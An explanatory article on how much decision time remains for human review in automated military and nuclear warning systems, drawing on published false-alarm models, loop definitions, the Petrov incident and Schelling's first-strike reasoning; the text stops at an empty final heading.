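# Human review and decision time in automated military response

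## What is decision time, and what is a human review step?

An automated response system detects a threat and either carries out a military or cyber response, following preset or learned rules, or prepares one for a person to approve. Warships carry such systems to shoot down missiles that are seconds away. Nuclear-armed states run partly automated networks that warn their leaders of an attack, and network defenders use software that cuts an intruder off from their computers. In each case, a response is useful only for a limited time after the first sign of an attack, and machines and people both use up some of that time.

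Decision time is the part of the warning time that remains for human judgement. A human review step is a required pause in which a person approves, changes or refuses the response before it happens. Review is the obvious guard against a false alarm (a warning of an attack that is not happening), but the warning may not leave enough time for it.

### One warning, minute by minute

The US procedure for answering a Russian missile attack is unusually well documented. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, the nuclear analyst Blair (2019) gave a timeline of the procedure, measured in minutes after the Russian launch.

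At about minute 1, infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of the rising missiles. By minute 4, early-warning teams at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, and at Strategic Command, which directs US nuclear forces, must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear attack is under way. If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach by phone, which takes until about minute 9. The head of Strategic Command then briefs the president for roughly a minute on the threat, the options and their consequences.

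The president has from minute 10 to minute 17 to deliberate. Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight between minutes 10 and 15. At minute 17 the president names an option and proves his or her identity with a code. The Pentagon war room sends out the launch order, the missile crews authenticate it, and the first land-based missiles leave their silos at minute 22. The salvo ends at minute 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

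Without the nuclear detail, three stages remain: sensing, judging and executing. They match three of the five official functions of US nuclear command described in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026): situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The other two, planning and the upkeep of the forces, go on beforehand. Cortino and Murphy add that the functions will blur together in a real crisis, so the separate stages are a simplification for analysis.

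### The subtraction

Let W be the warning window, the time from the first detectable sign of an attack to the moment when a response no longer works. Let S be sensing time, which covers detecting the sign, classifying it and reporting it. Let E be execution time, from the order to the completed response. Decision time D is the remainder:

D = W − S − E

A review step takes some time R out of D. The margin M is the decision time that remains after the review:

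M = D − R

If M is negative, the reviewed response comes too late.

Take a window of 30 minutes, with 10 minutes of sensing and 5 of execution. Then D = 30 − 10 − 5 = 15 minutes, and a 6-minute review leaves M = 9. Now suppose that software compares the sensor feeds and drafts the report, so that sensing takes 3 minutes instead of 10. Decision time rises to 22 minutes and the margin to 16. (The 30 and the 5 come from published accounts of US launch procedure. The 10, the 3 and the 6 are illustrations.)

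So a state's own automation can add decision time, contrary to the common view that automation pushes people out of decisions. An opponent's automation can still have that effect by shortening W. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* that AI can give leaders more "decision space" while keeping a human decision in the loop. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI to speed up the confirmation of threats by combining data from many sensors. They also describe software that shortens E by composing an authenticated launch message once a person has decided.

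It is uncertain how far any of this has gone. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that states have begun to integrate advanced AI. Two months later, the retired US general Shanahan (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into these systems.

Software also cannot reduce S below a certain minimum. According to Saltini and colleagues, the US system raises an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat. On Blair's timeline, the ground radars do not detect the threat before minute 10, nine minutes after the satellites do. If the second sensor has to be a ground radar, S cannot fall to 3 minutes, however fast the computers are. The two accounts are not fully consistent, since in Blair's, officers notify the president before the radars confirm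 anything. Either way, a very short S probably means that the president deliberates on satellite data alone.

### How good are the 30 and the 5?

The 30-minute figure holds up well for missiles fired from Russian territory. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) reports that US planners took 30 minutes as the limit and set aside at least five for the launch sequence, which left 25 for detection, assessment, communication and decision together. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) also gives 30 minutes for missiles from the far side of the planet, but only 15 for missiles from submarines close to the coast. With W = 15 and the other illustrative numbers unchanged, D is zero before any review begins.

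The five-minute value for E is more debatable. In 2018 Blair wrote that as many as 400 missiles could be out of their silos less than five minutes after the president's order. In his slower 2019 timeline, the first launch comes five minutes after the decision and the salvo ends five minutes after that. According to a declassified 1975 RAND report (listed in National Security Archive, 2019), Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Five minutes is a fair value if getting the first missiles out is enough, but ten is closer if the last one must be clear before the warheads land.

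We can put Blair's 2019 numbers directly into the formula. The first sign comes at minute 1 and the first impact at minute 27 at the earliest, so W = 26. Sensing, notification and briefing run to minute 10, so S = 9. Execution runs from minute 17 to minute 27, so E = 10. That gives D = 26 − 9 − 10 = 7 minutes, less than half the 15 minutes in the worked example.

Other analysts give different estimates. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, quote a maximum of twelve minutes for the president's decision. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes at best. These figures are reconstructions of a procedure that no president has ever completed, and they probably differ partly because analysts disagree about what counts as sensing. The differences matter a great deal for review, because a 6-minute review would leave six minutes to spare out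 of twelve and one out of seven, but would exceed Lewis's two-to-three-minute estimate by at least three minutes.

Saving minutes also doesn't automatically give the person who decides more time. Blair describes what insiders call "jamming", which means pressing the president to authorise retaliation quickly. President Obama had directed the Pentagon to find ways to increase warning and decision time, but exercises still featured jamming. In some high-threat situations, the briefing might shrink to 30 seconds, and the president would then have six minutes or less to decide.

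### What closes the window

W depends on the defender's equipment at both its start and its end, as well as on the missile's flight time. Sensors determine when it starts. The first US missile-warning radars, which the Air Force completed in 1961, gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive. Satellites that detect the launch itself came in the 1970s, and on Blair's timeline they now start W one minute into a flight of about half an hour.

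When the window closes depends on the response a state is considering. For missiles in silos, it closes when the attacker's warheads arrive. This is the reasoning behind launch on warning, which means retaliating on the basis of sensor data before the attack lands. US officials use the term "launch under attack", and Falcone and colleagues date its adoption as a posture to 1979. In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, Ford (2010) stresses that keeping the option to launch on warning is different from having a policy of doing so, a distinction often missed in public debate. The United States and Russia have both kept the option without committing to the policy.

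A second-strike force can survive an attack and then retaliate. The standard example is missile submarines at sea, which can wait months for orders, according to Blair's 2018 article. For such a force, W is very large, provided that someone with authority survives to give the order and communications still work. During the same attack, a president may therefore have seven minutes to decide whether to launch missiles from silos, but days to decide whether to launch them from submarines.

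Falcone and colleagues build a proposal on this difference. They call it "decide-under-attack" and credit the idea to the retired admiral James Winnefeld. The president could respond to a warning by ordering a delayed strike, which would go ahead even if the president died. If the alarm proved false, the president could cancel it. The proposal relies partly on simulations in which hundreds of silo missiles survive a Russian first strike. Blair, by contrast, called the silos and the command network acutely vulnerable, and he wanted to abolish the silo missiles for that reason. On either view, the shortage of time comes largely from vulnerable forces and command links, which a state can change.

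Vulnerability also determines crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first out of fear of being struck. If both sides have secure second-strike forces, striking first does not prevent retaliation, and neither side has to act on a doubtful warning. Leaders whose forces would be destroyed in their silos have a reason to use them early, and the other side knows they do.

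### Seconds, minutes and days

Automated response systems fall into three rough classes by the length of their usual window. The table gives one example of each, with illustrative numbers. The middle row repeats the worked example.

| Class of system | Usual window | W | S | E | D | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point defence against incoming munitions | seconds | 30 s | 8 s | 12 s | 10 s | 15 s | −5 s |
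| Air and missile defence, nuclear warning | minutes | 30 min | 10 min | 5 min | 15 min | 6 min | 9 min |
| Conventional strike planning, cyber response | minutes to days | 24 h | 10 h | 2 h | 12 h | 1 h | 11 h |

Point defence means a last-ditch weapon, such as a ship's gun that fires at a missile on its final approach. A person who needs fifteen seconds to check the screen and decide cannot review each shot when only ten are available. That person has to exercise judgement earlier, when choosing whether to switch the system on, which direction it covers and what kinds of object it may fire at. When decision time is long, review is easier to fit in: an hour spent reviewing a plan to isolate part of a network adds little risk if the intruder needs a day to do harm. Most of the dispute over review concerns the middle class, because there a few minutes either way change the sign of M.

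The boundaries between these classes are loose. A self-spreading cyber attack may leave its victim no more time than an incoming shell would, and a strike on a mobile launcher that is about to drive off must happen within minutes even if the planning took a week. Nuclear decisions fall into more than one class. Shanahan notes that leaders may have minutes under launch on warning and days or weeks in other situations.

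### Who can stop the response

A person may have time to make a decision but lack the power to act on it. That power is usually described in terms of a "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains the terms using the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Humans are out of the loop when a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. They are on the loop when operators can monitor the weapon and halt it. They are in the loop when the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

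That last category even includes "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody steers after launch. For a review step, it is more useful to take "in the loop" in its stricter everyday sense, in which nothing happens until a person approves. US policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that this does not require a human in the loop.

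An operator might see a track labelled "hostile, 80 per cent" with a ten-second countdown, and still be unsure when the countdown runs out. If the operator is in the loop, the weapon needs a button press to fire, so it does not fire. If the operator is on the loop, the button stops the weapon, so it fires because nobody has pressed it. If the operator is out of the loop, there is no working button and the weapon fires whatever the operator thinks. The operator has the same training, information and doubt in all three cases. The cases differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, which is likely when time is short.

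If the margin is negative, meaning that a review takes longer than D, a system with a human in the loop responds too late, while a system with a human on the loop responds without review.

Some scales make finer distinctions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* sets out ten levels, starting with fully manual work. At one of them, the human has only a limited time to veto an action. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, use five levels. At the third, where a machine carries out limited tasks under supervision, they consider passive monitoring insufficient and call for enforced review cycles. Their wider scheme also includes mandatory human checkpoints, in effect review steps, at set thresholds of escalation.

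The word "review" can refer to three different powers. A required pause delays action but doesn't require anyone to think about it. A required approval blocks the action until someone approves it. A right to veto lets the action go ahead unless someone objects. The review step defined above combines the pause with the approval.

A US nuclear launch requires one human approval, the president's, but no rule sets a minimum time for deliberation. The Congressional Research Service (2024) states that the president does not need the concurrence of military advisers or Congress, and that neither can overrule the order. Blair notes that advisers on the call may try to talk the president out of it.

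De-alerting comes close to a pure pause. It covers physical measures, such as storing warheads apart from their missiles, that make a launch take hours or days. This increases E and, if anything, reduces D. If the window is 30 minutes and execution takes several hours, the state cannot launch on warning. A false alarm therefore cannot trigger such a launch, but the state must be able to absorb a real attack and respond later. Brown and Lewis recount that the Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review rejected lower alert rates because they could make a crisis less stable, since an adversary might attack before the other side had finished putting its weapons back on alert. Brown and Lewis would rather have the president order the military to plan for retaliation over days, which lengthens W.

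Other reformers want to add approvals. Under one proposal that Blair discusses, the defence secretary would have to confirm that an order came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it is legal. The proposal applies to orders to use nuclear weapons first, when there is usually no incoming missile to limit the time for a decision.

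## How does less time turn a false alarm into a real attack?

A false alarm does little harm if someone recognises it as false before a decision is due. If the deadline comes first, leaders must decide whether to act without knowing whether the warning is real. Three models estimate how often the United States and Russia would face that situation. The earliest provides timings and alarm counts. The later two also include how long it takes to recognise an alarm as false, and the last estimates what leaders might do if that takes too long.

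### How an alarm reaches the president

Six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980 prompted Marsh's master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985). To work out how much time the US warning system left for a decision, Marsh split a missile's flight into stages and assigned a duration to each.

A satellite needs about two minutes to detect a launch and report its direction, and the system takes another half-minute to classify it as a threat. A second kind of sensor, normally a ground radar, picks up the missile three to seven minutes later. NORAD's commander then takes half a minute to state high or low confidence. Carrying out a launch order takes at least three minutes, though Marsh thought six was more realistic, given people's shock and disbelief.

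For a land-based missile with a 30-minute flight, these figures give W = 28, S = 4 to 8 and E = 3, so the president has 17 to 21 minutes, or 14 to 18 if E = 6. That is at least twice the seven minutes on Blair's timeline, mostly because Marsh allowed less time for executing the order. For a submarine missile with a 12-minute flight, W is only 10, so the president has three minutes at best, and none if the launch order takes six minutes to carry out.

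Officers hold up to three conferences about a warning signal. Duty officers at the command posts hold the first, a missile display conference. If the sensor site confirms the signal, more senior officers join a threat assessment conference, and if confidence is high, the president joins a missile attack conference. According to NORAD figures that Marsh obtained, there were 999 display conferences about possible threats, six threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences between 1977 and 1983.

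Marsh used two terms more narrowly than officials often do. "Launch on warning" requires evidence of an attack from only one kind of sensor, while "launch under attack" requires it from two. Her estimate of the risk depends almost entirely on which rule applies.

Six serious false alarms in about six years average one a year, though her table covers seven years. Under launch on warning, accidental war could therefore come after one year on average if presidents always retaliated. Under launch under attack, a second false alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first to overlap with it for long enough. At one alarm a year, the chance of that is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, so the expected wait for such an overlap is about 19,500 years.

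The second figure is much too reassuring because it depends on the alarms being independent. A training tape or a faulty computer chip can put false missiles on several displays at once, and *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists both among the known causes of false warnings. Alarms also come in clusters. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) reports that three more malfunctions set off the US system within months of a major false alarm in November 1979. However, Marsh pointed out that a second alarm soon after a first would make officers suspect their equipment, which lowers the danger somewhat.

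Even the number of threat assessment conferences is uncertain. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* reported five between January 1979 and June 1980, while the NORAD table lists four for all of 1979 and 1980.

### The unresolved-alarm formula

Marsh asked how often two alarms coincide. The later models also ask how often a single alarm outlasts the decision time.

Suppose that alarms arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and that one alarm makes the next neither more nor less likely. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. Suppose also that the time needed to clear an alarm follows an exponential distribution with mean τ. The chance that an alarm lasts longer than D is then e^(−D/τ), and multiplying by the arrival rate gives the number still unresolved at the deadline each year:

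unresolved alarms per year = λe^(−D/τ)

This example uses illustrative values of λ = 10 a year and τ = 3 minutes. With D = 12 minutes, the rate of unresolved alarms is 10 × e^(−4), or 0.18 a year. With D = 6 minutes, it is 10 × e^(−2), or 1.35 a year. Halving the decision time raises the rate more than sevenfold, from about one unresolved alarm every five and a half years to more than one a year.

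Because D is in the exponent, each lost minute multiplies the rate by the same factor, here about 1.4. Halving the number of false alarms would reduce the rate only as much as adding 2.1 minutes to D.

The value of τ matters just as much, but there is little evidence for it. In their *Appendix and Supplement*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used a mean between one and six minutes, with 3.5 most likely, taken from work by Wallace and Sennott in the 1980s.

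### Fifty per cent in a long crisis

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the sequence from a strategic alarm to a launch. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack unless they adopted launch on warning, and that both superpowers probably expected to have to adopt it in a serious crisis. They also used NORAD's data on false alarms to produce the best-known estimate in this literature, that a lengthy crisis had about a 50 per cent chance of producing an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

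They worried that leaders would act on bad information. Wallace told Peace Magazine that the system had too many locks for an unauthorised release to grow into a strategic exchange.

The formula shows roughly how a figure like 50 per cent can arise, although this is a reconstruction and not the 1986 paper's own calculation. At the 1983 rate of 255 display conferences a year, a 30-day crisis would contain about 21 alarms. Suppose τ is 3.5 minutes. If every alarm looked like an attack by land-based missiles and left about 20 minutes to decide, there would be a 6 per cent chance that at least one would outlast the deadline. If every alarm looked like a submarine attack and left 3.25 minutes, about eight of the 21 would outlast it. Both decision times are central values that Barrett and colleagues derived from the 1986 paper. The result depends heavily on what kind of attack the false alarms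 resemble, and 50 per cent lies well inside the range between these two cases.

The estimate has a large gap. As Barrett and colleagues pointed out, it applies only once a crisis has begun, and Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises begin. Marsh also criticised a 1984 paper by Sennott and Crissey for counting every display conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, and for assuming that retaliation follows automatically when an alarm takes too long to resolve. The 1986 result partly answers the second criticism because it concerns alarms that *could* trigger an attack. The first criticism probably still partly applies, because NORAD cleared nearly all of those conferences without going further.

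### From an unresolved alarm to a launch

Barrett and colleagues tried to supply the missing steps with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how smaller failures combine into a large one. The top of the tree is a launch in response to a mistaken warning, and two branches lead to it, one for calm periods and one for crises.

In a calm period, an alarm leads to a launch only if it is serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers pass it up to the president, and the president orders a launch. In a crisis, a display-level alarm can start the same sequence if it lasts longer than the decision time. Multiplying the yearly alarm rate by the probability of each later step gives the yearly rate of launches along that path.

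In a crisis, NORAD needed less evidence from its sensors to conclude that an attack was under way. According to an account by Blair that Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and had high confidence in an attack if any two of them indicated one. Intelligence already points towards an attack in a crisis, so a false warning from one faulty sensor is enough to produce high confidence. NORAD also feared sabotage, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

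Barrett and colleagues used ranges for the inputs. They assumed that the most likely rate of crises was one every 50 years and that each would last 13 to 30 days, and they took alarm rates from the 1977–83 table. Across 10,000 random combinations of these inputs, the mean chance of inadvertent nuclear war was 2 per cent a year and the median was 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the mean falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

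The main weakness of Barrett and colleagues' model is its last step, the leader's decision. For calm periods, they found one relevant case. In 1995, Russian warning systems mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile, and the Russian leadership did not launch. From that single case, their statistical method gives an average chance of one in three that leaders would launch the next time. They found no cases during crises, so they treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely. These numbers reflect how little evidence there is about leaders' decisions, and they affect the final estimate a great deal. The researchers also used alarm data that were thirty years old and treated Russian procedures as roughly the same as American ones.

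Their comparison of shorter and longer decision times is more useful because the same guesses about leaders apply to both. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. In the version where leaders ignore warnings in calm times, it would fall from 0.3 to 0.03 per cent. With τ = 3.5, an alarm has about a 40 per cent chance of lasting longer than 3.25 minutes and a 0.3 per cent chance of lasting longer than 20. The total risk falls proportionally less than this chance does because, in the fault tree, the more serious alarms can lead to war even when there is plenty of time.

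An unresolved alarm therefore needs one more factor before it becomes a launch. Let p be the probability that leaders launch on an alarm they have not resolved:

mistaken launches per year = pλe^(−D/τ)

If, for illustration, p is 1 in 100, the earlier rates of 0.18 and 1.35 a year imply one launch in about 550 years and one in about 75 years. Secure submarines keep p low because a president who has them can let the deadline for launching the silo missiles pass, while fear of being struck first raises it. Waiting also helps show whether the alarm was false because, as Marsh noted, if officers are still conferring after the predicted moment of impact and nothing has landed, there was probably no attack.

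A false alarm can be dangerous even without a launch. Borning (1987) describes a false warning during which bomber crews started their engines and an airborne command post took off in Hawaii, while three duty officers conferred for three minutes. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* warns that the other side could detect such preparations and respond, which would seem to confirm the original alarm.

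### If alarms clear in some other pattern

If the length of false alarms follows an exponential distribution, an alarm that has already lasted ten minutes is as likely to clear in the next minute as one that has just begun. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this distribution for mathematical reasons, without data to support it. The choice has a large effect on how much difference a minute makes in their model.

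The table uses illustrative numbers to compare three patterns. In each, λ is 10 a year and the mean clearing time is 3 minutes. In the mixed pattern, nine in ten alarms are easy and take 1 minute on average to clear, while the rest are hard and take 21 minutes on average.

| How alarms clear | Unresolved per year, D = 12 | D = 6 | D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | 0.18 | 1.35 | 5.1 |
| Always after exactly 3 minutes | 0 | 0 | 10 |
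| Mostly easy, some hard | 0.56 | 0.77 | 2.1 |

If every check takes a fixed time, shortening D has no effect until D falls below that time, and then every alarm goes unresolved. Cutting D from 12 minutes to 6 matters much less if a few alarms are very hard to clear, because those alarms would still be unresolved after 12 minutes.

Real alarms probably show both patterns. A false satellite signal may clear at a fairly predictable moment, when radar should detect a missile and doesn't. An unexplained sensor failure or an unfamiliar rocket could remain ambiguous for much longer. So a sevenfold effect from halving D is only one possible result, though more time never increases the number of unresolved alarms.

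False alarms are more common early in a warning system's life, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), which gave this as a reason for China not to adopt launch on warning.

### Warn now or wait?

The formula treats the alarm as a problem to clear before a deadline, but someone also has to decide when to pass the warning on. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models that decision for an intelligence analyst who serves a senior decision-maker.

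In each period the analyst can issue an alert or wait for another signal. An early alert may prove unnecessary. Waiting brings more evidence, but every planned response needs a minimum lead time, and an alert that leaves less time than that counts as a missed alert.

The analyst first uses the newest signal to update the probability of each possible state of the crisis, then projects those probabilities forward to estimate when an attack might come. Next, the analyst compares the expected loss from issuing an alert now with the expected loss from issuing it in each later period. If alerting now has the lowest expected loss, the analyst issues the alert. Otherwise, the analyst waits one period and repeats the calculation.

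Blum and Paté-Cornell illustrate this with Pearl Harbor. From 27 November 1941, US listening stations picked up nothing from the Japanese aircraft carriers. Naval intelligence concluded that the ships were still in home waters, but a fleet trying to cross the open ocean undetected would also have been silent. Each half-day of silence therefore made an attack on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, slightly more probable.

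On 5 December the modelled probability of an attack on Oahu within four days was still only about half a per cent, and Manila Bay remained a far likelier target. Even so, the calculation supported an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack. A very small probability was enough because Blum and Paté-Cornell had treated an unwarned strike there as 100,000 times as bad as an alert.

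The paper says that it had almost no historical evidence for those costs and that the date depends strongly on them. The method also cannot reveal that the analyst's starting beliefs are wrong. More important for missile warning, the model assumes that an attack is certain to come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. That assumption is reasonable for the Pacific in late 1941, but not for a missile-warning system, in which all the known alarms have been false.

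Without that assumption, the choice at a single moment comes down to a threshold. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of failing to act on a real one. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of a real attack is above

F / (F + M)

Suppose, using illustrative numbers in arbitrary units, that waking the president for nothing does 1 unit of harm and failing to wake the president during an attack does 1,000. Waking the president is then justified once the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that launching by mistake does 100 units of harm, while losing the silo missiles does 5 because the submarines survive. Launching is then justified only above about 95 per cent. The same signal can therefore justify a phone call but fall far short of justifying a launch. An automated response system that used one threshold for both decisions would either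 warn far too late or launch on far too little evidence.

The response takes E minutes of the lead time, plus R if there is a review, and the analyst can wait for more signals only during what remains. When the lead time shrinks, the analyst has to decide on fewer signals, perhaps before radar data arrives that could contradict the satellite's.

### Petrov's fifty-fifty

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a 1983 false alarm from Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the watch officer, and his job was to alert the leadership to a US attack. The system registered five American missile launches and gave the warning its highest confidence rating. A siren sounded and a red screen flashed the word "launch". Petrov later said he had a funny feeling in his gut and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He reported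 a malfunction to his superiors.

By his own account, the man in this story didn't know whether the alarm was false when he acted, although people often tell it as if he did. He stopped the alarm from going further on a judgement that he thought had an even chance of being wrong.

More time looking at the same screen probably would not have helped him much, because the satellite data already looked as convincing as the system could make them. He needed a different kind of evidence, which could have come from radar data or from the context. Five missiles would have been a strange way to start a nuclear war, and Marsh observed that a massive launch is much easier to judge than a small one.

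Context could also have made the false alarm more believable. East–West tension was high in 1983, and under the NORAD rule quoted earlier, such tension could have counted as the second piece of evidence.

Petrov's choice is less reassuring as a rule for warning officers. On the illustrative figures above, a 50 percent chance of a real attack is far too low to justify a launch but far more than enough to justify alerting a superior. If the attack had been real, Petrov's report would have used up minutes that Soviet leaders could not recover. Barrett and colleagues class the incident as roughly equivalent to a threat assessment conference that went no further. This single case shows that an unresolved alarm can end harmlessly, but it gives little idea of how often another officer would have made the same choice.

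### Can automation buy the time back?

Faster data processing shortens S and so lengthens D. Marsh points to this benefit, as do Horowitz and colleagues. If software lengthens D from 6 to 9 minutes, the illustrative rate of unresolved alarms falls from 1.35 to 0.50 a year.

Whether the gain lasts depends on how those three minutes were used before. Marsh described a system in which a person observed and evaluated the data at every step of sensor processing. If software removes those checks to save time, the warning arrives sooner but less well understood, and people must interpret it during D instead. If τ rises from 3 minutes to 4.5 as a result, then with D = 9 the rate returns to 1.35, so the faster sensing has not lowered it. Horowitz and colleagues worry that automation can make warning systems harder for their users to understand, and that users may then defer to the machine.

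Faster and more sensitive sensors can also raise λ. A 2.7-fold increase would cancel the three-minute gain. Display conferences about possible threats rose almost sixfold, from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Marsh attributed the increase partly to more sensitive sensors, along with more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference.

Commanders may also use the saved time to act sooner. Horowitz and colleagues describe "tight coupling", in which one action in a system sets off the next, leaving people little opportunity to step in. If an earlier warning simply leads to an earlier launch, the person deciding gains no extra time. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt their ability to retaliate after a first strike to accept more of these risks, because such states value speed most.

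A longer D can be misleading when the extra time comes from requiring less evidence, as it does under crisis procedures. In the inputs that Barrett and colleagues used, dropping the requirement for a second kind of sensor raises the most likely US decision time against land-based missiles from about 15 minutes to 20. With τ = 3.5, this cuts the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline to about a quarter of what it was. But it also allows display-level alarms, which averaged 143 a year, to lead to a launch decision. With the requirement in place, only threat assessment conferences could do so, and they averaged fewer than one a year.

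Automation is easier to justify when it helps people rule out an attack. In Marsh's account, NORAD staff cleared an alarm by telephoning the sensor site, comparing the signal with more than 4,000 known objects in space, looking for solar activity and asking whether intelligence expected a test launch. Computers can do much of this quickly. In the illustration with D = 6, cutting τ from 3 minutes to 2 lowers the rate to 0.50 a year, the same as adding three minutes of decision time. Faster checking also leaves the requirement for a second sensor in place.

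Outsiders can't tell which of these effects has been larger in practice. According to Barrett and colleagues, as of 2013 NORAD had chosen not to release figures on false alarms since the mid-1980s.

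## Does faster response encourage a first strike or deter it?

The false-alarm models assume that the defender's actions don't affect whether an attack is coming. In a real crisis, the opponent reacts to what the defender does. If one side speeds up its response, the other may grow more afraid of an attack and strike first, or it may conclude that attacking would bring certain retaliation and hold back.

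### The burglar downstairs

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot because he expects the other to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether the same reasoning could lead two rational states into a war that neither wanted.

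The basic choice involves two costs. Suppose that peace costs nothing, that striking first costs a, and that absorbing the other side's first strike costs b, which is larger. Let q be the chance that the other side is about to attack. A state that strikes pays a for certain. A state that waits pays b with probability q and otherwise pays nothing, so its expected cost is qb. Striking first is therefore cheaper when

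q > a/b

This is a special case of a more general formula in Schelling's book, and it assumes that the loss from striking is the same whether or not the other side was about to attack. It is also the same as the earlier threshold for acting on a warning, F / (F + M), where F = a is the loss from acting on a false alarm and M = b − a is the extra loss from failing to act on a real one.

The table shows how the threshold moves, with illustrative numbers in arbitrary units.

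| Situation | a | b | Strike if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| The opponent's faster weapons make going second worse | 60 | 150 | 40% |
| The state's own faster weapons also make going first cheaper | 30 | 150 | 20% |
| Both sides have secure second-strike forces | 95 | 100 | 95% |

The state in the second row is more dangerous only because its opponent has bought faster weapons. It has done nothing itself, and its intentions are the same as before.

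Two separate things happen in the last row. The opponent's secure forces raise a, because retaliation will arrive however well the first strike goes. The state's own secure forces lower b, because an attack no longer disarms it. If a equals b, going first brings no advantage and the threshold is 100 per cent. (The formula only covers states that strike out of fear. A state that expects to profit from a war has no need of a threshold.)

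### Does fear feed on itself?

Schelling tried to show mathematically that fear on one side should increase fear on the other, round after round. At first he could not, although the idea seems obvious.

He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally, and assumed that both sides knew both chances. He scored peace as 1, a simultaneous attack as 0, a successful surprise attack as h, and suffering one as −h. Both sides wait if neither side's chance of an irrational attack exceeds 1 − h. With h = 0.5 the limit is 50 per cent, so if each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, neither chooses to attack. If one side's chance rises to 80 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence. The first side can foresee this, so it attacks too.

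Mutual fear therefore either leaves the risk of attack unchanged or leads both sides to attack. A gradual change in military speed may show no effect until very late. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, h can rise from 0.5 to nearly 0.8 without changing either side's choice, but both sides attack once it passes 0.8.

A gradual spiral appears if the householder shoots out of nervousness rather than calculation. Schelling also found that a spiral can arise between states that calculate, through their warning systems. A warning system can miss a real attack or report a false one, and for a given budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A frightened state requires less evidence before it attacks, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent sees this and requires less evidence too.

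Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 1 per cent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 2 per cent. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 10 per cent. Short decision times probably make states react more strongly to the risk of attack by the other side, because a state that cannot wait has to act on less evidence.

### The advantage of haste

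Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that accidents do not start wars by themselves. Someone has to decide to attack, and he found it hard to imagine anyone doing so over a false alarm if there were no pressure to strike first. If a government gains nothing by striking an hour earlier and loses nothing by striking an hour later, it can wait to see whether the war is real. The advantage of striking quickly is therefore a cause of war in its own right, separate from any quarrel between the two sides.

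Schelling's example was keeping some nuclear bombers in the air at all times. Critics said that this made accidents more likely, and Schelling granted the point for the sake of argument. But bombers already in the air would survive a surprise attack, so the United States would be under less pressure to react to an ambiguous warning. The Soviet Union, knowing this, could be calmer too. Keeping bombers in the air could therefore lower the risk of accidental war even if it led to more accidents.

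Schelling also found, contrary to military instinct, that a state can benefit from losing its ability to achieve surprise. Suppose that one side has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and that h is again 0.5. The other side will strike first in self-defence, and both lose. If the second side loses its ability to achieve surprise, it no longer gains by attacking, so it waits, and both sides do better on average. Schelling concluded that a state in this position should visibly reduce its own capacity for surprise, or even pay to improve its enemy's alert system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, and who should each be willing to buy the other a padlock if he cannot afford one.

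### Swarms at close range

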